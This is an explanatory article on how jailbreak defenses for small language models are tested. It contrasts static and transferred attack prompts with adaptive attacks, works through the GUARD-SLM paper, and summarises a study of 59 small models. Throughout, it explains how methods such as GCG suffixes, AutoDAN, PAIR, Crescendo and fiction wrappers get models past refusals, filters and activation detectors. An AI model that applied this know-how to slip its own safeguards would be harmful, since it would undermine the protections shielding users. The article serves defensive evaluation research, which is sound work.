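# Jailbreak defenses for small language models tested only against static or transferred attacks

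## How jailbreak defenses for small models are tested

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with fraud or malware. A jailbreak defense is anything added to the model to prevent this, such as an instruction, a filter or further training. To test a defense, researchers take a list of harmful requests, rework each one with an attack method, send the results to the protected model and count the harmful answers. The count depends heavily on where the attacks came from. Researchers have tested many defenses for small language models only against prompts that were already in circulation or had been tuned on a different model. A low count in such a test is weak evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who studies it first.

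### Small models and open weights

A small language model can run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) defined small models as those with up to 5 billion parameters, the numerical weights a model learns in training, and tested 59 of them. The smallest had 135 million parameters. The 5 billion limit is a convention, and other papers set it at 8 billion.

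People run small language models on desktops, phones and wearables and in cars, often offline. Offline use keeps private data on the device, but it also removes the safeguards of a cloud service, which can trace suspicious requests and run a second large model as a moderator. Nobody sees the requests that a phone handles by itself, and Wang and colleagues point out that a phone has little computing power to spare for a heavy filter.

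Developers publish the weights of many small models on Hugging Face, a public repository where anyone can download them. An attacker who does so has white-box access, meaning they can read the weights, watch the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, sometimes with the scores the model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access to a cloud model would require a leak or an insider. With a published small model, the attacker has the same file as the defender, so a white-box test reflects an ordinary situation.

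The attacker may well know the defense too. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask testers of image classifiers to assume this, following Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography. They let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A filter or hidden instruction that ships on every phone meets neither condition very well, whereas a new random choice for each input meets both.

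### Five kinds of defense

The defenses fall roughly into these kinds:

- Added instructions surround the user's prompt with text that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Input changes rewrite or scramble the prompt before the model reads it, in the hope of breaking an attack that depends on exact wording.
- Filters block a prompt or an answer, for instance because a classifier labels it harmful or because it does not look like ordinary language.
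- Detectors read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and stop the answer if these resemble the activations of known attacks.
- Further training changes the weights, usually by pairing attack prompts with refusals.

Papers group these defenses differently. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) count a system prompt (the developer's standing instruction) among the defenses built into the model, whereas Wang and colleagues count safety reminders as interventions on the prompt. The grouping matters little for testing, because an attack succeeds only if the defended model, meaning the model together with everything meant to protect it, outputs a harmful answer.

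Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the attacker plants text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. Researchers test defenses against prompt injection in similar ways, and some studies cover both problems.

### One test from request to score

*HarmBench* is a widely used framework for such tests, and its steps are typical. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests; *HarmBench* has 510, of which 400 are text only. An attack method turns each request, such as one for a phishing website, into a test prompt, perhaps by wrapping it in a story or appending a string of odd characters. The defended model replies to this prompt. A judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier, then checks the reply against the original request and returns 1 if the reply is harmful in the way requested and 0 if not.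 The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that result in a 1.

Seemingly minor settings, such as the maximum reply length, can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching judges used in earlier papers, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

The number of tries matters even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a paper that had reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper had allowed its own attack 392 replies per request, counting it as successful if any of them succeeded, but had allowed the rival only one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 works is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak,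 to Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 replies per request and highly random sampling, 83% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. An ASR can therefore be interpreted only alongside its attack budget, meaning the tries, queries or hours of computation allowed per request.

A defended model can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing every request. Testers therefore also send harmless requests and report the ones it declines as false refusals.

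### Four kinds of attack

Attacks differ in how closely they are tailored to the defense being tested. Static attacks are the least tailored. They use prompts from a fixed collection, which nobody changes in response to the defense. Such collections are easy to find. *JailbreakBench* (2024), for example, archives jailbreak prompts for reuse, although it also accepts every other kind of attack. Static prompts are easy to run and make results reproducible. But they were collected because they worked on some earlier model, and the designers of a new defense can read them, train on them, or adjust the defense until the prompts stop working.

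A transferred attack is a prompt optimized against one model and then tried on another. Often the first model is the undefended version of the second, and the two share most of their weights. The test is less demanding than that similarity suggests, because the prompt was optimized without the defense in place. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain that a defended image classifier can look robust merely because its weak points have moved. They found one whose accuracy hardly changed under transferred attacks but fell to zero under a direct attack.

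A generic optimized attack uses a standard published method to search for prompts that work on the model under test. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose, token by token, a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by complying. It is slow, taking about 256,000 queries to find one short suffix, by the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). GCG also optimizes only for the model's compliance, so a filter for strange-looking text placed in front of the model may stop every gibberish suffix it produces. The attack success rate (ASR) then drops to nearly zero, but the tester has learned nothing about how the defense handles harmful requests in fluent English.

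In an adaptive attack, the attacker both designs the attack with knowledge of the defense and optimizes it against the defended model. For the filter just described, the search would have to reward prompts that both get past the filter and draw a harmful answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker starts once the defense is complete and can start again if the defender changes it.

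### Static and worst-case success rates

The difference between a static test and an adaptive one is easy to write down. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the harmful requests and $M(p)$ the defended model's answer to a prompt $p$. Let $J(r, M(p))$ be the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on whether that answer fulfills request $r$. In a static test each request $r_i$ comes with a prompt $s_i$ that existed before the defense:

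$$\text{ASR}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(r_i, M(s_i)\big).$$

For the worst case, let $P_B(r_i)$ be all the prompts for request $r_i$ that an attacker who knows the defense could find within a budget $B$. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{p \,\in\, P_B(r_i)} J\big(r_i, M(p)\big).$$

Since the verdicts are only 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 as soon as a single prompt within reach works. (Both formulas suppose that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If it samples at random, every repeat counts against the budget.)

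The worst-case formula comes from research on images, where Carlini and colleagues measure robustness by taking the greatest error that any sufficiently small change to each image can cause, then averaging over images. A jailbreak prompt need not resemble the original request, so the size of the change has no natural limit, and the budget has to limit the attack instead.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two rates can differ. A developer protects a small model with a filter trained on prompts much like those in a public collection, then tests it on 100 harmful requests, each paired with one prompt from that collection. The filter blocks 95, the model refuses 2 more, and 3 get harmful answers, so the static ASR is 3%. An attacker who knows about the filter then gets 200 queries per request to look for wordings that the filter passes and the model answers. At least one such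 wording can be found within that budget for 60 of the same 100 requests, so the worst-case ASR at that budget is 60%.

A tester can't observe that 60% directly. Suppose the tester runs two attack methods against the defended model. One succeeds on 40 requests and the other on 30, with 24 in common, so together they succeed on 46 and the measured adaptive ASR is 46%. The other 14 vulnerable requests are counted as safe only because neither method found a prompt that works. If the tester had reported the two methods separately, the highest figure would have been 40%, which is why both Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues advise taking the best attack for each example before averaging.

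Any measured adaptive attack success rate (ASR) is a lower bound on the worst case, as long as the judge's verdicts are right. The tester tries only some of the prompts that an attacker could find within the same budget, so the best attack the tester finds cannot be stronger than the best one available to the attacker. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary accuracy testing, where a random sample gives an estimate that is right on average, whereas a measurement of vulnerability can err only by making the system look safer than it is. They use the term "obscurity" for the weakness that the chosen attack fails to find.

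A high measured attack success rate (ASR) refutes a claim of robustness, since one working attack is enough to do so. A low ASR could mean either that the defense is strong or that the attack is weak, and we can't tell which from the number alone. ASR under a static attack measures only how well the defended model resists people who copy known prompts from the internet, but that is worth knowing for some products.

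### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers defending image classifiers faced the same problems years earlier. They were trying to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier mislabels them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten proposed methods for detecting such images. One method trained the classifier to put manipulated pictures of digits in a separate class, and it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made against the unprotected network. When they ran the same attack against the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion.

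The next year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single leading conference. Seven of them made gradients useless to a standard search but did not eliminate the images that the classifier got wrong. Attacks that worked around the damaged gradients defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. One defense resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The remaining two defenses, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples, kept the robustness that their papers had claimed. That robustness was modest, with 47% accuracy under attack for one and 15% for the other, which was tested against a smaller distortion.

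Hardly any defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of the newer defenses and bypassed all of them using only well-known techniques. Some of the original evaluations had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. In others, the attack had optimized the wrong quantity. For instance, one defense gave each class its own detector, and an attacker needed to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier had wrongly predicted. The designers' attack targeted all the wrong classes at once. An attack that targeted one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

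Tramèr and colleagues concluded that tests with existing attacks, including attacks fitted to earlier defenses, are useful only as a sanity check. They argue that someone has to design the real test by hand for each defense, and that no automated tool can replace that work, because for any given attack, one can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. They also recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.

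Researchers testing language model defenses have mostly not adopted these habits. Nasr and colleagues judge current testing practice to be worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago. Their fitted attacks got past most of twelve published defenses more than 90% of the time. The attack tools are also worse. Gradient search over pixels is reliable and takes little compute, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens, and a small change of wording can shift the model's behavior unpredictably. Expert humans still routinely beat the automated methods. A generic optimized attack's failure is therefore even weaker evidence of a good defense for a language model than for an image classifier.

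## How to tell which attacks a published defense was tested on

Papers on jailbreak defenses usually report one attack success rate (ASR) for each attack method, but readers can tell little from the method's name about how hard the test was. A row labeled GCG could mean that the researchers downloaded old GCG suffixes, optimized new ones on a different model, ran the standard search on the model under test, or rewrote the search to get around the defense. Readers can find out which from the account of how the prompts were made, which is often in the threat model, the dataset description or an appendix, far from the results.

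### Five questions to ask

A reader can put these questions to a paper in order:

1. Where did the attack prompts come from?
2. If someone optimized them, on which model?
3. Was the defense switched on at the time?
4. Do the same types of attack appear in the defense's training data?
5. Did the attacker know how the defense works?

A paper's list of sources is a better guide to where its prompts came from than its description of them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers defenses on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Its 74 prompts came from Reddit, safety forums, GitHub repositories and earlier papers, so this was a static test, even though the paper describes them as an updated set "targeted at the defended model evaluation", which sounds like an adaptive attack.

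*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that work on the input, is much clearer about its attacks. It states that its prompts "come from public circulation" and that its attacker doesn't know which defense is in place. This setup is justified because the audit's purpose is to find failures, and ordinary prompts are enough to show them.

If an optimization method produced the prompts, the reader needs to know which model it ran on. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks and 15 defenses, assuming an attacker who sees only the model's text output. GCG needs gradients, which such an attacker doesn't have, so they report using GCG prompts optimized on a substitute model. Transferred prompts like these can work very well on one model and hardly at all on another. With 15 tries per request, prompts from the Adaptive method succeeded on every request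 against Vicuna but on only 2% against Llama 2, both open models from 2023 that appear in many jailbreak experiments. On Llama 2, plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time, and prompts from another transferred method, DSN, succeeded 97% of the time. A paper that tested Llama 2 only with the Adaptive prompts could have reported an attack success rate near zero for almost any defense.

Searching a paper for the word "adaptive" can also mislead, because the method named Adaptive adapts its prompts to a model, not to a defense. So does SimpleAdaptive, one of the attacks in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* The word "static" causes similar trouble. *SoK*, a survey of filters and other guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), classifies guardrails as static or dynamic by whether they alter the prompt, not by how they were attacked.

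An attack optimized on the model being defended is still only a transferred attack if the defense was off during optimization. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports both kinds of attack on its defense, JRS-Rem, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The researchers optimized an image patch against the undefended model, and it worked on 79% of 100 examples. With the defense on, the same patch worked on 12%. To check whether the defense had only moved the weakness to other patches, they also optimized new ones with the defense on, and these worked on at most 14%.

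Some researchers who build detectors never attack the model and the detector together. They measure each separately and multiply the results, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduces a detector called MTK and defines an "evasion" rate as

$$\text{eASR} = \text{ASR} \cdot (1 - \text{TPR}).$$

Here TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of attack prompts that the detector catches. The formula correctly gives the share of prompts that both jailbreak the model and escape the detector only if the two events are independent. If 50 of 100 prompts jailbreak the model and the detector misses 10 of the 100, the formula gives 5%, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 10%, depending on which prompts the detector missed. An adaptive attacker would search for prompts that both jailbreak the model and escape the detector.

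Overlap between a defense's training data and its test is easy to miss because every test prompt can be new. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to reason about safety before answering suspicious prompts. They took 10,000 prompts from the training part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests rewritten with tactics from real chats, and built training examples from 1,500 that the model had failed to refuse. They also used 250 prompts from WildJailbreak's test part to choose which larger model would act as the teacher. If someone scored the finished model on that test part, the test would contain new prompts but use many of the same tactics as the training data.

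Nasr and colleagues warn that designers who rely on known attacks run a high risk of overfitting, because public collections are small and real attackers will go beyond them. They add that a defense that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat with a new attack. Designers can reduce the problem by keeping whole attack types out of the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, distinguishes testing on these held-out attacks, which measures how well a defense generalizes, from running a fresh attack on the defended model, which can reveal weaknesses the defense itself created. MTK's designers had only harmless prompts and harmful prompts without jailbreaks, so every attack type in their test was new to the detector.

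The choice of attacks can decide whether a defense appears to work. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* reports a test of Qwen-1.8B-Chat with a filter that screens prompts for improbable text. With the filter, the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated mutation and selection, fell from 27% to 1%. That result alone would suggest nearly perfect protection. But the success rate of PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request in fluent language, rose from 41% to 63%. The increase is probably variation between runs, since a filter can't make a model more willing to answer.

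Finally, the attacker's knowledge of the defense matters only if it changes the attack. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found that successful jailbreak prompts draw a model's attention away from the harmful request. Their defense, Attention Sharpening, concentrates the model's attention on fewer words. For the main test, they gathered prompts that had already worked on the undefended models, so the ASR without the defense was 100% by construction. In an appendix on adaptive attacks, they reran GCG with the defense switched on, and the average ASR fell from 42% to 23% at the strongest setting.

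The test in that appendix is better than the main one because GCG's gradients passed through the altered attention. However, Hu and colleagues did not change what GCG searches for, so the attack was closer to a generic optimized attack than to an adaptive one. The attackers of JRS-Rem knew the threshold at which the defense steps in and changed their search to penalize any patch that came near it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also tests its new detector, RTV, against an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of it.

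### GUARD-SLM: a worked example

*GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, March 2026) is a good paper for trying the questions because it has an almost perfect headline result and a detailed appendix. It counts models with up to 8 billion parameters as small, and its defense is meant to add almost no computing time.

GUARD-SLM classifies a prompt using activations from the single pass the model must make over it anyway before answering. It takes the activations at the prompt's last token from one layer and passes them to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, here harmless and malicious prompts. If the activations fall on the malicious side, the model refuses. Otherwise it answers as usual. Mia and colleagues tried several layers and chose the one that best separated the two groups.

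They then tested the defense on Llama-2-7B with harmful requests from *HarmBench* and nine types of attack. The ASR was 0% for eight types and 0.74% for the ninth. The table below lists these rates, along with the number of prompts of each type in the classifier's data and the ASR without the defense, both from the appendix.

| Attack | How it works | Prompts in the classifier's data | ASR without defense | ASR with GUARD-SLM |
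|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts by mutation and selection | 1,370 | 100% | 0% |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | 2,080 | 78.3% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon | Hides the request in a coding task | 520 | 61.0% | 0% |
| TAP | A second model refines several versions in parallel | 520 | 58.5% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Sets the request inside nested fiction | 520 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Jailbroken | Applies a set of hand-designed tricks | 1,560 | 21.6% | 0.7% |
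| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request after each reply | 1,370 | 18.0% | 0% |
| ICA | Shows the model examples of harmful answers first | 520 | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | Searches for a suffix with gradients | 1,370 | 0% | 0% |

The judge was GPT-4o-mini for the undefended model and GPT-4o for the defended one, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

Mia and colleagues took the optimized prompts from a public GitHub repository and merged them with existing collections. They don't name the model the prompts were optimized on. Their list of settings covers the classifier and the generation of answers but none of the attacks, so a reader can't tell how long any search ran.

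The GUARD-SLM paper does not describe any attack run with the defense switched on. PAIR and TAP would have suited such a test because both revise a prompt after seeing the model's reply, so they could have adapted to GUARD-SLM's refusals.

**Training data.** The appendix lists 94,320 prompts: 52,000 harmless prompts, 32,490 plain harmful requests and 9,830 jailbreak prompts. These are presumably the training set, because the caption assigns them to "activation analysis", the paper's name for the step that trains the classifier. They include all nine attack types used in the test. Mia and colleagues describe the result as robustness to "unseen jailbreak prompts", but while the *HarmBench* requests may well have been new to the classifier, the attack types were not. DeepInception, for example, wraps every request in much the same story, so most of the text in a test prompt could match text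 from training.

**Knowledge of the defense.** No attacker in the paper knew about GUARD-SLM. The researchers criticize defenses that add safety instructions for remaining vulnerable to adaptive prompts, but they did not test their own defense against such prompts. In their conclusion, they leave "more complex, unseen, and adaptive jailbreak attacks" to future work.

These answers indicate that the test used static or transferred attacks. The test is good evidence that the classifier recognizes nine known types of attack on Llama-2-7B, but weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who tries something else.

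Another table in the appendix suggests that the classifier may recognize the format of an attack more than the harm in the request. Using activations from the first layer, it caught every AutoDAN prompt on all three models tested, but only 50% to 53% of plain harmful requests, meaning those without a jailbreak. Mia and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks leave clear traces at every depth, but the first layer does very little processing, so the traces there could be surface features such as length or layout, which an attacker might be able to change. The classifier can also detect harmful content, because it does better on plain requests when it reads deeper layers, catching 96.5% of them at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B. Measuring how much it depends on format would require testing it on new kinds of attack.

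The age of the models also limits the result. The three test models (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B v0.2) and most of the nine attacks date from 2023. The classifier has to learn a new boundary for each model, and the paper has no results on small models from 2025 or 2026. It also gives no false-refusal rate, although the researchers set aside 200 harmless prompts for evaluation. They published their code and data, which makes the missing tests easier for others to run.

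### An attack that failed without the defense

GCG's 0% against GUARD-SLM means nothing by itself, because GCG also scored 0% on Llama-2-7B with no defense. The same is nearly true of ICA, at 1%. A measure from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, makes the problem plain. They define the defense success rate as the relative fall in ASR,

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

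where $\alpha$ is the ASR without the defense and $\alpha_d$ the ASR with it. For AutoDAN the result is $(100 - 0)/100 = 1$, a perfect score with a large drop behind it. ICA also gets a perfect score, for a drop of one percentage point. For GCG the formula gives $0/0$, which has no value.

GCG also failed on other models. In a separate test with different harmful requests, Mia and colleagues tried its prompts on seven undefended small models. The attack success rate was below 1% on six of them and 43% on the seventh, Yi-6B. The researchers suggest that some jailbreak methods do not carry over to small models trained to follow instructions.

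Results from other researchers make that explanation doubtful. The GCG prompts that Luo and Han used had success rates of 100% on Vicuna and 42% on Llama 2, compared with 83% and 7% for plain harmful requests. Their 15 tries per request account for part of the difference from GUARD-SLM's figures, but GCG clearly raised the success rate on both models. Hu and colleagues ran GCG for 2,000 steps and count Mistral-7B v0.2 among the models most vulnerable to it. In the GUARD-SLM paper, GCG's success rates on the same version of Mistral were 0% and 0.5%.

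The GCG prompts in the GUARD-SLM test may have worked poorly on these models because they were optimized on others, but the paper describes the attack in too little detail to rule out other causes. Whatever the cause, a near-zero attack success rate across several undefended models suggests a problem with the attack, so that column shouldn't count when judging the defense.

The GCG results for rival defenses are also noisy. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 3% with a defense called SelfEval and 4% with SmoothLLM, but 0% without any defense. This could be because SmoothLLM changes prompts at random or because the judges differed. Gaps of a few percentage points in such a table are too small to rank defenses.

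### How common static testing is

Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that most defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection no longer face strong adaptive attacks. They describe reusing a fixed set of known prompts as common practice and cite eight works for it:

- Xie and colleagues (2023), who proposed the self-reminder defense
- Piet and colleagues (2024)
- Chennabasappa and colleagues (2025), who built LlamaFirewall
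- Zhu and colleagues (2025), who built MELON, a defense against prompt injection
- Luo and colleagues (2025)
- Li and colleagues (2025)
- Meta's Llama team (2025)
- xAI (2025)

They also say that Xie and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2023) and Shi and colleagues (2025) each ran an optimized attack but used a generic algorithm unchanged.

These are examples, and Nasr and colleagues do not say how many papers they checked. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defenses they tested, but they picked those defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, so the share in the literature may differ.

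Nobody seems to have counted how many defenses for small models have been tested against adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues compare 20 defenses by whether the code is public, what access each defense needs and what resources it needs to run, but have no column for the kind of attack used to test it. They found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys measured attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone. Wang, Ji and colleagues note in their guardrail survey that evaluations concentrate on specific jailbreak benchmarks, but they don't give a figure.

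*Chasing Shadows* (2025), the closest thing to a census, checked papers on language models and security for a list of common pitfalls, such as leaving unclear exactly which model was used. Papers on the security and safety of the models themselves had about 20% of the pitfalls on average. Across all topics, authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that were at least likely to be present in their papers, so readers have good reason to check the methods directly. These figures don't measure how often authors test with adaptive attacks.

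Research on prompt injection shows a similar pattern. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) cites four defenses whose designers did not test them against adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defenses that had low attack success rates under static attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small model, had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks.

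### Seven recent papers compared

The table below sorts seven papers from 2025 and 2026 by the attacks they used. Each tested a defense on at least one model with up to 8 billion parameters. The papers came from searches of the preprint server arXiv for defenses of small models and for adaptive tests, so the table is not exhaustive. It probably overrepresents adaptive tests because some searches looked specifically for them.

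| Paper | Small models | Attacks on the defended model | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia and colleagues (GUARD-SLM) | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B | Nine known types, with optimized prompts from a public repository | Static or transferred |
| *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* | Six models, 1B to 4B | 74 prompts from forums, GitHub and earlier papers | Static |
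| Shi and colleagues (EASE) | Three models, 1.5B to 3B | 250 WildJailbreak prompts in the comparison of teacher models | Static |
| Hu and colleagues (Attention Sharpening) | Three models, 7B to 8B, and one of 9B | Prompts that had worked without the defense; GCG rerun with it on | Transferred, then generic optimized |
| *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (MTK) | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | Several attacks, including a version of GCG | Described as adaptive |
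| *Revisiting JBShield* (RTV) | Llama-3-8B | Attack by someone with full knowledge of the detector | Adaptive |
| *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (JRS-Rem) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image patches optimized to avoid triggering the defense | Adaptive |

Adaptive testing is clearly feasible at this size, and *Revisiting JBShield* calls it "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". The two clearest examples in the table are defenses that work on a model's activations, where an attacker with the weights can compute gradients through both the defense and the model. The three papers on models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, or on defenses built specifically for small models, are the ones that used static or transferred attacks.

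The table can't be used to rank the defenses by strength because the attackers had different access and budgets, and measured robustness depends heavily on the budget, according to *EvalSafetyGap*. An adaptive test with a short search can be easier to pass than a static test with well-chosen prompts, so readers still have to check how hard the attackers tried, even for the papers in the bottom rows.

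## Whether the attacks work on the small model without the defense

A low attack success rate (ASR) isn't evidence that a defense works if the attack also fails without it, as GCG did in the GUARD-SLM test. Testers therefore need to run the same attacks on the same model with the defense switched off. The results of this control are harder to interpret for small models than for large ones, since a small model may fail to give a harmful answer because it didn't understand the prompt.

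### Three rates to compare

A full control needs three rates, all measured on the same requests with the same judge and attack budget. As before, $\alpha$ is the attack's ASR without the defense and $\alpha_d$ its ASR with it. Let $\alpha_0$ be the ASR of plain harmful requests on the undefended model. Then

$$\alpha - \alpha_0 = \text{what the attack adds to plain asking}, \qquad \alpha - \alpha_d = \text{what the defense takes away}.$$

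*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports the first difference, counting negative values as zero, because an ASR alone does not show whether an attack is effective. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses a similar measure called the Resilience Gap. The benchmark's attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by only 7.57 percentage points overall. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses the second difference to measure how well a defense works.

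*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the undefended rate matters. It describes a defense that trains a model to move its internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model. Five models trained this way were tested with 2,000 GCG suffixes tuned on 20 source models. With the defense on, suffixes from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on every target. This was a large improvement for Mistral-7B, where suffixes from most of the other source models had worked about a third of the time without the defense. On the other four models, the same group of suffixes had worked only 1% to 6% of the time without it. On one of those four, Llama-3-8B, the rate was about 1% both before and after, so the test could not have detected any benefit.

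Even the suffixes tuned on Llama-3-8B itself worked for only 5 of 100 requests without the defense and 1 of 100 with it. If the defense had no effect, each of those six successes would be equally likely to occur in either run, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen by chance with probability $2 \times (6+1)/2^6$, or about 22%.

Wertheizer and colleagues attribute the 5% to Llama-3's safety training. But two other attacks in the same paper, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on at least half of the requests against the same undefended model. An attack's success rate also depends on how it is run. GCG suffixes tuned on undefended Vicuna-7B worked 5% of the time in the transfer experiment. In a separate experiment with different GCG software, the defense cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna by 32 percentage points, so the undefended rate must have been at least 32%.

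*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports a much stronger white-box attack that succeeded on every request against all 40 undefended models tested, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

A tester also cannot reuse a control from another model. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), 86.5% of Llama-2-7B's answers to a set of jailbreak prompts were safe without a defense, compared with only 35.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the same prompts. A perfect defense could therefore lower the share of unsafe answers by 13.5 percentage points on Llama-2-7B and 64.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

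### A study of 59 small models

Wang and colleagues report the broadest set of undefended results for small models, covering 59 models from 15 families. They used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 risk categories, and scored the answers with a single judge, the Llama-2-13B classifier from *HarmBench*. They turned off random sampling, limited answers to 512 tokens and repeated every experiment five times. They also ran the same tests on two larger models for comparison, and later added five defenses.

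They count 12 attack methods, but one of these is the plain question, so there are 11 real attacks:

- GCG and four other white-box methods rely on gradients.
- AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive need the model's token scores.
- HumanJailbreaks inserts the question into fixed templates that people wrote and shared online.
- PAIR and PAP rewrite the question, in PAP's case with persuasion techniques.
- Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and moves toward the harmful request over several turns.

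The average attack success rate (ASR) across all 12 attack methods was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models. Even without an attack, 22 models gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions. The table shows some of the results, with one of the larger models in the last row.

| Undefended model | Plain question | Human-written templates | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | PAIR | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
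| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 88.6% | 72.9% | 48.6% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 14.3% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 87.1% | 74.3% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.4% | 37.7% | 85.7% | 82.9% | 54.3% | 42.9% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 71.4% | 71.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 82.9% | 35.7% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B v1.0 | 71.4% | 59.7% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 77.1% | 41.4% |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 52.9% | 2.3% | 0% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.0% | 21.1% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 72.9% | 45.7% |

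Wang and colleagues also checked which model properties correlate with a high ASR, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. General ability, measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, had a correlation of −0.71 with the ASR of plain questions and −0.60 with that of PEZ, one of the gradient methods. For Crescendo and SimpleAdaptive, the correlations were +0.54 and +0.55. More capable models tended to refuse plain questions more often but were more vulnerable to these two elaborate attacks.

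Model size mattered less. Its correlation with the average attack success rate was +0.11, which is not statistically significant, although it reached +0.44 for AutoDAN and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive. A longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also seemed to make models more vulnerable to long prompts. AutoDAN succeeded on 17% of questions against the version of Phi-3-mini with a 4,000-token window and on 33% against the version with a 128,000-token window.

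These correlations don't establish causes, because the model families also differ in training data and methods. Still, they are a reason not to drop an attack permanently, because one that fails on today's small model may work on a more capable successor of the same size.

### Refusing and failing to understand

A low ASR does not necessarily mean that a model is safe. MobiLlama-0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of the questions when asked plainly, so it had not learned to refuse them, yet Crescendo succeeded on only 1.4% of the same questions.

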